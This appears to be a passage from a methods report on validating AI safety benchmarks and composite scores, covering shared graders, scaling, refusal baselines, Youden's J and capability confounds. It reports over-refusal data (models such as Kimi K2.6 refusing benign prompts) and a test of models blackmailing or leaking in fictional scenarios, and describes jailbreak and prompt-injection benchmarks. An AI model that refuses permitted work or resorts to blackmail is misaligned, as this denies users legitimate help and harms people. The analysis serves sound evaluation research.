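Language models can also grade text they wrote themselves. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. The same model then rated the answers. A separate method also rated them, by turning the text into numbers and finding which of five sample statements each answer most resembled.

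The model's errors had a variance of 0.21, against 0.87 for the separate method. GPT-4o's errors in rating the same answers varied almost as little, so Vera Pichardo attributes the low variance to language models in general rather than to a model marking its own work. Greater accuracy may be a simpler explanation for at least part of it. The model gave exactly the intended rating 73% of the time and the separate method only 50%, and a more accurate rater will tend to have a smaller spread of errors.

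Replacing a safety score's grader with another company's model is weak evidence of independence, because the new model may make many of the same errors. The more independent method was also the less accurate one here. A noisy grader adds random error, which tends to weaken a real relationship between two scores, so a low correlation with a poor independent grader is only weak evidence against a composite.

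Checking some grades by hand helps show where a shared grader would do the most damage. In Pal's jailbreak study, one person re-graded 10% of the replies. Agreement between this person and the automatic judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Agreement tended to be lower for models with higher jailbreak rates, with a correlation of −0.96.

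Two safety scores that both relied on this judge would therefore share most of their errors on the weakest models, which also contribute most to a correlation. The errors also affect comparisons between individual models. Phi-3.5-mini had a jailbreak rate of 25.4%, compared with 17.4% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. When Pal subtracted the share of incoherent replies from every model's rate, as a deliberately harsh check, the two rates were nearly equal, at 16.2% and 15.3%.

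### No scaling against the same pool

Min-max scaling gives 100 to the best model in the pool on each component, no matter how safe the models are. If a baseline uses the same scaling, its best model also gets 100, so a leading model's 100 on both is not evidence that either score is valid.

A model's score in Pal's composite, described earlier, depends on which other models it is scaled against. The study's jailbreak rates show how large this effect is. Phi-3.5-mini's rate of 25.4% gets 74 points out of 100 when scaled against all twelve models, but 100 when scaled against only the six small ones. Mixtral-8x7B's rate of 41.0% gets 49 points in the full pool and 0 among the six large models.

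The two nearly identical parts of that composite are the jailbreak rate and the increase from the plain-prompt rate to the jailbreak rate. Plain-prompt rates ranged from 1.8% to 16.8%, while jailbreak rates ranged from 9.4% to 70.8%, so subtracting the plain-prompt rate barely changes the models' order. Comparing these two parts would have been circular even on an absolute scale.

Scaling a single component this way does not change its correlation with anything, but it does affect a composite, because the extremes of the pool determine how much each component counts. Suppose a sixth model joins the five invented ones. It leaks data on 76% of privacy probes, where the previous worst was 24%, and is within the existing range on everything else. The other five models' privacy scores are now close together near the top of the scale. Although models A through D have not changed, A rises from 60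 to 67.2 and overtakes B, which stays at 65, and D moves ahead of C.

A baseline's lead over a model can also change if the baseline joins the pool that sets the scale. In the earlier example, the program that refuses everything was outside the pool and scored 75, ten points more than B. If it joins, its zero for honesty makes every other model's honesty look better, and B rises to 70.3, cutting the lead to 4.7 points.

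The UNDP's 1990 Human Development Index, which used min-max scaling, had the same problem. McGillivray and White pointed out in 1992 that a country could improve on every component and still have its index fall if other countries improved faster. Similarly, if model D's share of truthful answers rose from 65% to 67% while the best model's rose from 80% to 90%, D's honesty score would drop from 40 to 34.

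In 1994 the UNDP switched to fixed end points. According to McGillivray and Noorbakhsh, these were 25 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $40,000 for income, with anything higher capped. They have some reservations about the change, because some readers may want a relative index and the end points are still a matter of choice. Moving the lower limit for life expectancy from 25 to 30 years would be just as reasonable, and would raise that component's standard deviation from 0.193 to 0.210, giving it more influence on the ranking.

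Fixed end points are the better option for testing a safety score. They can be arbitrary, but the choice is visible and stays the same when a new model arrives. They are also easy to find for most safety components. For example, a rate of successful jailbreaks already runs from 0% to 100%.

### Chosen before the results are seen

A baseline can meet the other four conditions and still be a biased choice. Suppose a publisher has a composite and five possible baselines, all equally good at predicting incidents, so that their ranking on a given set of models depends only on luck. The composite has a one in six chance of ranking last, so it has a five in six chance of beating at least one baseline, and the publisher can report that comparison.

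Researchers have the same freedom when they run the comparison, because they choose which models to include, which correlation to use and how to treat missing values. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* gives an example from research on brain signals. In one early study, Höfel and Jacobsen wrote that "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves", meaning that they looked at the results to decide which stretch of the recording to test. The article commends their openness and adds that researchers often alternate between looking and testing for months, until they no longer know which came first. Without a correction, this produces too many false positives.

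Registering the plan in advance lets readers check the order of events. Vera Pichardo committed the hypotheses, statistical tests and analysis code to a timestamped public record before generating any of the 345 survey answers. The plan included three draft write-ups for different outcomes. The comparison with GPT-4o, which changed the interpretation, was added later, as disclosed in the paper. A strict reader might therefore give it less weight, but it counted against the explanation the study set out to test, so a biased choice seems unlikely.

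If researchers make a choice after seeing the results, the next best option is to disclose that. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest that benchmarks publish a figure for how far a change of reference can move a score. Their own figure is 6.3 points, the upper end of the interval for the first annotator. They state that they picked it from 24 measured changes after seeing them all, and that the second annotator's results would have given 3.4. Without that disclosure, readers would not know that the choice of annotator nearly doubles the benchmark's apparent sensitivity.

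### Independent measures can still correlate, or be irrelevant

Independence depends on how two scores were produced, not on whether they correlate. Two sound measures of safety should correlate because both respond to the same thing. Rejecting every baseline that correlates with the composite would leave only baselines that could never support it.

The OECD handbook gives the example of the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on measures such as patents, internet use and schooling. GDP is not one of its components, but the index correlates with GDP per head at about 0.69, as one would hope if technology makes countries richer. The handbook adds that rich countries may simply spend more on technology.

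A 2005 version of the OECD handbook went further and claimed that "High correlation suggests high quality of the composite indicator". The corresponding section of the 2008 edition omits this sentence, which was sensible because a third factor can make a poor index correlate with a good criterion, and the criterion itself may be poor. In the technology example, Norway is far from the trend line because oil revenue raises its GDP. Its GDP is therefore a bad guide to its technology, and the mismatch is no reason to rate the index lower.

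A comparator can meet all five conditions and still not be worth using. For example, the number of letters in a model's name shares no inputs, grader or scaling with any safety score, and anyone could choose it in advance. But it wouldn't matter if a composite failed to correlate with it, and predicting incidents better than it does would show very little about a composite's value. Choosing a relevant comparator requires an argument about what the score is for. A company that wants to prevent data leaks should test its composite against leaks, even if some other incident count is easier to obtain.

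References made separately may also share a bias, as seems to have happened in the Swedish part of the personal-information benchmark. The expert's reference there matched the first annotator's marking on 71.3% of prompts and the second's on 66.0%, so both it and the issued reference were closer to the first annotator's marking. Switching between the two references changed the first annotator's score by only 0.78 points, compared with 7.55 in Hindi. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute the small change to this shared bias, but with 341 Swedish prompts the interval is wide enough to include a large change in either direction. A publisher who saw only the 0.78-point change might conclude that the issued reference was neutral.

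### Comparing a score with itself

Comparing a composite with something computed from it is useful for studying how the score behaves, but it can't show whether the score measures safety.

Ablation means removing one component and recalculating the score from the rest. In the invented example, removing honesty leaves A and B tied at 80, and C and D tied at 46.7. B therefore ranks above A in the original only because of honesty, which matters to a reader who cares mostly about jailbreaks and privacy. Breaking a score down into its parts can also show differences that the total hides. In the OECD handbook's example, Finland scores 74 on technology and Japan 70, but Finland scores 19 for patents and Japan 100.

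Changing the weights shows whether a ranking depends on them. The OECD handbook suggests drawing 10,000 random sets of weights and reporting the highest, median and lowest correlation with an outside measure. This shows readers the whole range, which reporting only the best set would hide. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh tried eleven arbitrary weightings of the HDI, some of which left out a component, and each correlated with the official version at between 0.953 and 0.997.

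Some of this stability comes from overlap between the components. If the three components were unrelated and had equal spread, averages using the same eleven weightings would correlate with the equally weighted average at between 0.70 and 0.96. The HDI's correlations are higher because its components rise and fall together. This supports the more favourable of Cahill's two readings, that the index is robust to its weights, although a robust index can still be redundant.

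A developer can also use one composite to track successive versions of a model. Here the components, the grader and the scaling should all stay the same, whereas a test of validity needs them to differ. If the score falls after an update, the developer has a reason to investigate. Fixed end points matter here too, because without them a competitor's new release could lower the score of an unchanged model.

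When a test is shortened, the whole aim is also to agree with the original score. Safety benchmarks can contain hundreds or thousands of items, and running them all on every new version is slow and expensive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose analysis of eight safety benchmarks came up earlier, used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They found that 25 well-chosen items were enough to recover a composite score.

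Overlap would explain very little of such a result. If 25 items came from a pool of 1,000 unrelated ones, their combined score would correlate with the total at only 0.16. A short test can stand in for a long one only if the items it leaves out behave much like the ones it keeps. Choosing the items is a form of tuning, so the short version needs checking on models that weren't used to select them.

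A short test also has any flaws of the long one it reproduces. Refusing raises a model's score on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, while answering raises it on OR-Bench-Hard, so a model that refuses everything gets a plain average of about 67 out of 100 across the three. A model that gets two thirds of the items right on each benchmark also averages about 67. Twenty-five items could reproduce that average closely, but a reader still couldn't tell from it which kind of model they had.

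## Tests against trivial policies and single measures

The first baseline for a safety score should be a policy that does no safety reasoning, such as refusing every request. Evaluators can calculate this policy's score from the scoring rules without running a model. If a real model scores no higher, its score is not evidence that it can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

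On the R-Judge benchmark, always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 and beats five of 21 real models, as the first section mentioned. The figure follows from the definition of F1, the benchmark's headline metric. F1 combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

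Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A policy that labels everything unsafe catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share π of its labels are correct, so its precision is π. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π/(1+π)

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a policy that labels every record unsafe would have an F1 score of (2 × 0.527)/(1 + 0.527) = 0.690. The same policy would score 0.947 on a benchmark where 90% of records were unsafe and 0.18 where only 10% were, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsafe records.

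Wang and colleagues point out that this property of F1 was already known. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of safe records that the model labels safe). The always-unsafe policy has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it gets 0.5. A policy that labels a random share q of the records unsafe also gets 0.5 for any q, because its recall is q and its specificity is 1−q.

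The choice of metric makes a large difference for real models. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labels 97% of the safe records and has an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B correctly labels only 4% of them but, judging by its published figures, catches almost every unsafe record, which gives it an F1 of about 0.70. It therefore behaves almost exactly like the constant policy of labelling every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

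F1 can also score a model too low. GPT-4.1-nano flags about 39% of the unsafe records and 21% of the safe ones, so it can tell them apart to some degree. Yet its F1 is about 0.49, well below that of the policy that can't tell them apart at all. Specificity alone would not solve the problem, because a policy that always answers "safe" has perfect specificity.

### Refusal rate and Youden's J

The simplest rival to a composite safety score is the refusal rate. On harmful requests alone, a program that refuses everything scores 100%. Youden's J, a measure originally devised for medical tests, corrects for this by subtracting the refusals of harmless requests:

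J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that always refuses, never refuses or refuses at random has a J of 0. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a J of 1, and one that refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones has a negative J. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information.

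*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to check whether refusal rates rank models sensibly on biological research prompts. It has 47 sets of three prompts, each set requesting the same kind of protein-design work on different targets: a human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism (dual-use). Prompt lengths were similar across the three groups, and no technical keyword appeared in only one group, which rules out some easy ways to tell them apart. In May 2026, 19 models answered each prompt five times, and AI judges from other developers classified the replies.

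| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but its J is close to zero because it refuses benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses about twice as often overall as Grok 4.20, but Grok 4.20 has the highest J of the 19.

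A developer who tracked only the refusal rate would also have mistaken the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 for a safety improvement. The rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, but Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals were all of benign and borderline prompts, and J dropped by 65%.

Across all 19 models, refusal rate and J have a rank correlation of 0.78. Most of the models refuse very few prompts, and a model that rarely refuses can't have a high J. Among the seven models that refuse more than 40% of prompts, the correlation is −0.77. Both measures use the same replies, so neither correlation can show which is the better measure of safety. They do show that refusal rate is least informative about discrimination for the models that refuse most and so appear safest by that measure.

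A high J is desirable only if models should refuse the dual-use prompts, and whether they should is debatable. The prompts keep a legitimate research context, and someone who asks for a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated a second J from 15 separate prompts that they designed for any well-aligned model to refuse. On these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922, and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. Grok 4.20 comes first on both versions, and Kimi K2.6 stays low, at 0.085. A published J therefore needs a description of the requests that counted as harmful.

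J also scores each reply only as a refusal or a non-refusal, so partial answers count the same as full ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly answered 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, often with caveats, and nobody has yet checked how much useful help those answers contained.

The results also depend on how people access the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's four models carried the same safety-policy reason, which suggests that a filter may be producing many of them. When they retested five models under four other sets of background instructions, the refusal rates of the three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 percentage points. A composite can be compared fairly with a refusal rate only if both come from the same setup.

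### How much of a safety score is readiness to refuse

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tests 24 models on newly generated prompts instead of published ones. Its safety score is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses or answers safely. A separate over-refusal test uses harmless questions that look sensitive. Models with higher safety scores tended to refuse more of these harmless questions (rank correlation 0.836).

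Squaring the correlation of 0.836 suggests that roughly 70% of the variation in safety ranks is shared with readiness to refuse harmless questions, but this estimate is probably too high. The published scores give 0.836 only when the four Gemma-3 models are excluded. With all 24 models, the correlation is about 0.77, or 59% shared variation. Five of the 24 are Qwen 3.5 models with very similar scores, and keeping only one of them lowers the correlation to about 0.68, or 46%.

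The Gemma-3 figures are uncertain. The paper's main ranking gives Gemma-3-27B a safety score of 85.5%, but a table comparing two judges gives it 13.5% under what should be the same judge. If the lower figure is right, the model would fit the pattern after all, because it answers 99.7% of the harmless questions.

The same grader also scored both tests, so its errors could add to the correlation. These errors are unlikely to explain much of it, because a second grader ranked the models almost identically on safety (correlation 0.968).

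Readiness to refuse plausibly accounts for around half of the differences in these safety ranks, and possibly more, but not for all of them. GPT-5 mini handled 96.9% of the harmful prompts safely and still answered 92.8% of the harmless ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku leads by 2.4 points on safety alone, but its equivalent of J is 0.67, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5 mini.

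A program that refuses everything would score 100 on SSP-Bench's safety test, 100 on privacy and 0 on over-refusal. It would also score 100 on hallucination, because the benchmark penalises only wrong answers. Its average of 75 would beat 14 of the 24 models. Deniz and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the four scores separately.

Deniz and colleagues also tested an existing composite, the aiXamine leaderboard, against its own components. aiXamine averages nine safety tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two scan its output for harmful language. The researchers compared the rankings from the composite and its components with the ranking on their new harmful prompts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance.

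| aiXamine ranking | Agreement with the new safety prompts (tau) |
|---|---|
| All nine tests | −0.016 |
| The seven refusal tests | 0.670 |
| Best single refusal test | 0.658 |
| The two output-scanning tests | −0.121 |

One test did almost as well as seven, and far better than the full composite. The two output-scanning tests reward something different from refusal, so adding them cancels much of the signal. But the new prompts also mainly test refusal, so the comparison was likely to favour the refusal tests. The comparison is good evidence that the composite is a poor guide to refusal, but much weaker evidence that refusal is the better measure of safety. Picking the best single test after seeing the results also slightly overstates its performance.

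There is mixed evidence for Deniz and colleagues' claim that HELM Safety, the five-benchmark leaderboard from the first section, has the same problem. One of its tests, which rewards answering harmless requests, correlates negatively with the new safety prompts. But on the ten models that could be compared, HELM Safety's published average reached a tau of 0.600, slightly higher than the 0.511 for its refusal tests alone. Even aiXamine's composite reached 0.467 on these models.

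### Restoring the harmless prompts

Some jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests by changing how the text is written, then report how often models refuse. These benchmarks usually leave out harmless requests disguised the same way, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) included them in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in plain text and in disguise. Their main measure, the "harm gap", is the same quantity as J.

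| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Plain J | Disguised: harmful / harmless refused | Disguised J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 0.81 | 91% / 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 0.79 | 93% / 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 0.37 | 91% / 63% | 0.28 |

Judged only on the disguised harmful requests, the four models look about equally safe. Their refusal rates differ by at most 8 points, and four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. On the disguised harmless requests, the rates differ by up to 69 points. Llama-3.1-8B has the best score on the harmful requests, but on disguised text it does no better than a program that refuses everything.

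These benchmarks disguise the text and also add instructions telling the model that the text is in an unusual form, and either can cause the loss. When the researchers kept the instructions but left the text readable, they traced the loss to the instructions on two of the models and to the disguise on a third.

Counting only refusals of harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through stages of safety and instruction training. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, not a statistically clear change. Its J rose from 0.20 to 0.46, which implies that its refusal rate for disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%.

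Zhang and colleagues object that a score based only on harmful requests can't distinguish a model that understood a disguised request from one that reacted to its format. This holds whether or not refusing disguised text is sensible, a question on which they take no position. Refusing it could be sensible, since few ordinary users send such text.

The study covers only four small models and relies mainly on one disguise. Under a second disguise, Llama-3.1-8B kept a J of 0.18, so its complete loss of discrimination may be specific to the first. Mistral-7B couldn't interpret the second disguise at all and refused all 200 requests, which would have earned it a perfect safety score on a test with only harmful requests.

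### Both baselines applied to the invented models

A composite that beats these baselines contains something a trivial rule can't reproduce. The composite may still be useless for predicting harm, as the running example of five invented models shows.

Min-max scaling exaggerated the refusing program's lead over these models. With fixed end points of 0% and 100%, the program still scores 75, but A, B and D score higher. C and E don't, so the composite still doesn't rank every model above a program that does no safety reasoning.

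If the publisher also measures how often each model refuses harmless requests, an obvious fix is to replace the refusal component with J. The table multiplies J by 100 to put it on the same scale as the other components.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J × 100 | Composite with refusal rate | Composite with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 36% | 62 | 80.25 | 71.25 |
| B | 94% | 14% | 80 | 80 | 76.5 |
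| C | 90% | 5% | 85 | 74.25 | 73 |
| D | 82% | 4% | 78 | 79.25 | 78.25 |
| E | 78% | 6% | 72 | 73.5 | 72 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 75 | 50 |

All five models now score at least 21 points more than the refusing program. The program still scores 50 because it resists every jailbreak and leaks no personal data. To remove that advantage, the publisher would need to add harmless prompts to those components too, such as ordinary requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

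The second baseline, the refusal rate, tracks safety in use better than either composite does, as measured by the invented incident counts. Its rank correlation with safety is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the composite that includes the refusal rate and −0.4 for the repaired composite. The repair moves Model A from first place to last because it refuses so many harmless requests, even though it had the fewest incidents. The repair makes the composite harder to game but, on these figures, much worse at predicting incidents.

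A program that refuses every request would cause no harmful incidents, so it would also rank first on the criterion, the incident count. The publisher should therefore score this trivial policy on the criterion too, and record both the number of incidents and the number of legitimate requests left unanswered.

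## General capability as the rival explanation

A composite safety score can beat both the refusing program and the refusal rate and still mostly measure how capable the models are. In the invented example, a model that knows more facts will tend to do better on the honesty column, whether or not it is more honest. If most of a composite's components work this way, a developer could raise the score just by training a larger model.

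The obvious baseline here is a capability composite, a combined score on tests of general knowledge or reasoning. It must meet the same five conditions as any other baseline.

### Safety benchmarks against twelve capability tests

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked dozens of models for this problem. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

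A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its results on twelve tests, including MMLU (exam-style questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Winogrande (common-sense language puzzles). Each test was first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across 26 chat models. Principal component analysis then set the weights so that the sum varied as much as possible from model to model. The score captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve tests. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

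They then set the sign of each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score. The table shows some of these correlations.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
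| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. One of their yardsticks is the average correlation between two capability tests, 0.675. This is too low a standard for correlations with the capability score, which combines twelve tests and is less noisy than any one of them. By the part-whole formula, a single capability test would correlate with the combined score of the other eleven at about 0.80. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench reach roughly that level, so on this evidence they look like three more capability tests. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, correlates at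 0.62, which leaves more room for it to measure something other than capability.

A safety score that reliably falls as capability rises is as easy to predict from capability as one that reliably rises. WMDP is the clearest case, because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. The sycophancy benchmark also has a strongly negative correlation with capability, which Ren and colleagues describe as low. That description suits their purpose, since a developer can't raise the score by scaling up the model.

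The choice of metric can also decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20 on MMLU, while another, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96. For a group of answers with confidence c and accuracy p, the Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

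The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, so the first model scores better only because it is more accurate.

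Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". A column of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A low correlation therefore removes one objection to a safety score but gives no reason to trust it.

Their distinction between safety and capability benchmarks isn't always clear either. They count GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Its scores correlate with capability at 0.78. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used GPQA as half of their capability baseline, which seems like the better classification.

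### How much a safety score adds

A safety score can track capability closely and still improve predictions of harm. Measuring that improvement takes an outside criterion, such as freedom from harmful incidents. The usual measure is R², the share of the criterion's variation that the predictors explain. With one predictor, R² is the square of its correlation with the criterion. With two, it is

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

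Here r1 is the baseline's correlation with the criterion, r2 is the composite's, and r12 is the correlation between the baseline and the composite. Subtracting r1², the share of the criterion's variance that the baseline explains alone, gives the composite's incremental validity.

Suppose that a capability baseline correlates with the criterion at 0.60 and a safety composite at 0.65. Capability alone explains 0.36 of the variation. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.90, then

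R² = (0.36 + 0.4225 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.424

and the composite adds 0.064. If they correlate at only 0.50, R² is 0.523 and the composite adds 0.163. Someone who saw only the 0.60 and the 0.65 could not tell these cases apart.

The amount added can also be written as

(r2 − r1·r12)² / (1 − r12²)

If capability were the only link between the composite and the criterion, their correlation would be r1·r12. The composite adds something only to the extent that its correlation with the criterion differs from this product. The table holds the baseline's correlation with the criterion at 0.60.

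| Composite with criterion | Composite with capability | R² using both | Added by composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.523 | 0.163 |
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.424 | 0.064 |
| 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.463 | 0.103 |

The composite in the last row is the most weakly related to the criterion, yet it adds more to R² than the one in the second row. This happens only because the regression gives it a negative weight, meaning that among equally capable models, those with higher safety scores have more incidents. A publisher who reports only the increase in R² would present this as a success, so the sign of the weight matters as much as the size of the increase.

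Small samples also inflate the increase in R². With 18 models, adding a column of random numbers to the capability baseline would raise R² by about 0.04 on average, so an observed gain of 0.064 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of this kind on four benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In R-Judge, a model labels records of other agents' work, and always answering "unsafe" scores higher than several real models. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in the material an agent reads and test whether it follows them. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out.

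The researchers ran these benchmarks on up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so most of the analysis uses the other three benchmarks. For the capability composite, they gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions and averaged the standardised scores. They preferred this to the developers' published figures, which come from different test set-ups.

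They then compared capability and the safety scores with three outside variables, none of which comes from the four benchmarks:

- **Task success** is the share of 40 multi-step retail tasks that the agent completes.
- **Avoiding blackmail and leaks** covers 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information.
- **Jailbreak safety** uses 50 forbidden requests, each inside three published jailbreak templates.

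The capability row below gives plain rank correlations. The other rows give correlations after adjustment for capability, based on 19 to 21 models.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
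| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Task success isn't a safety outcome, so the lack of a detectable link with it, mentioned in the first section, isn't a failure of the safety scores. A safety score that predicted task success well, even after the adjustment, might be measuring some further skill. Wang and colleagues included task success to provide discriminant evidence, meaning a lack of agreement between measures of different things.

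The evidence is weak even for that purpose. The interval for the correlation between AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, which is consistent with a strong tendency for safer agents to complete fewer ordinary tasks. A study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, the detection limit, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.40.

In the worked example, the composite that added 0.163 to R² has a partial correlation of 0.51 with the criterion, and the one that added 0.064 has a partial correlation of 0.32. Both are below 0.62, so an audit of this size would probably miss them. By a standard approximation, an audit would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the first and nearly 80 models for the second, and few safety evaluations cover that many.

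AgentHarm's correlation of +0.72 with jailbreak safety is the only clear association in the table. Capability hardly correlates with jailbreak safety, so it can't explain this association. If the +0.72 is right, AgentHarm accounts for about half of the variation in jailbreak ranks. But the interval, which Wang and colleagues calculated by resampling whole developers, runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Squaring the two ends puts the share of variation between 3% and 94%.

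Both tests measure harmful compliance, meaning whether a model helps with a harmful request. Seven AI models that saw only neutral descriptions of the tests all put both in the same category, "harm blocking". The +0.72 correlation is therefore convergent evidence that two separate measures of closely related behaviour agree. It gives little support to AgentHarm as a measure of safety in general, and AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks is only +0.13.

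A general readiness to refuse could produce the same agreement, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both tests. Wang and colleagues checked this with harmless questions that look dangerous. Across 17 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.01 with how often the models refused these questions, which is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A further weakness is that two models have no usable AgentHarm score. When the researchers tried every possible pair of values for the missing scores, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval around the correlation would include zero.

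The audit also contains some direct evidence that safety isn't just capability. Among models with similar capability scores on MMLU and GPQA, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

### Correlations that depend on the models included

The apparent trade-off in the first section was between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Their correlation was −0.64 on seven models, which suggested that agents that refused harmful tasks were worse at recognising safe behaviour, but it was +0.02 on 18. Chance is enough to explain the early figure, because two unrelated rankings of seven models will have a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven.

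The later figure isn't stable either. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out a single developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also changed, falling from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. The nine-model result alone would have suggested that this safety measure mostly tested knowledge.

The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also weakened when the researchers added newer models, from −0.44 on 21 models to −0.16 on 40. On the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. The interval for the change includes zero, so this doesn't show that newer models differ from older ones. Still, the weaker result on the larger set makes −0.44 a poor basis for claiming that capable models are more prone to blackmail.

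A larger sample would reduce chance error but would not correct a biased choice of models. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, give an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on six capability tests. In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, the rank correlation between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, was −0.64, with an interval from −0.71 to −0.54. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.50.

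With 188 models, chance can't explain that reversal. Sha and Zhao attribute most of it to the mix of model sizes. Across the whole leaderboard, larger models tend to do better on both tests. Among the selected models, the correlation is still negative after adjusting for size, so differences in training or in how the models were selected probably also contribute.

The choice of capability baseline matters because, among those 188 models, adjusting a safety score for MATH would have nearly the opposite effect of adjusting it for MuSR. Averaging the two benchmarks wouldn't help much, because the average correlates with each at only √((1 − 0.64)/2), or 0.42, by the part-whole formula for two components.

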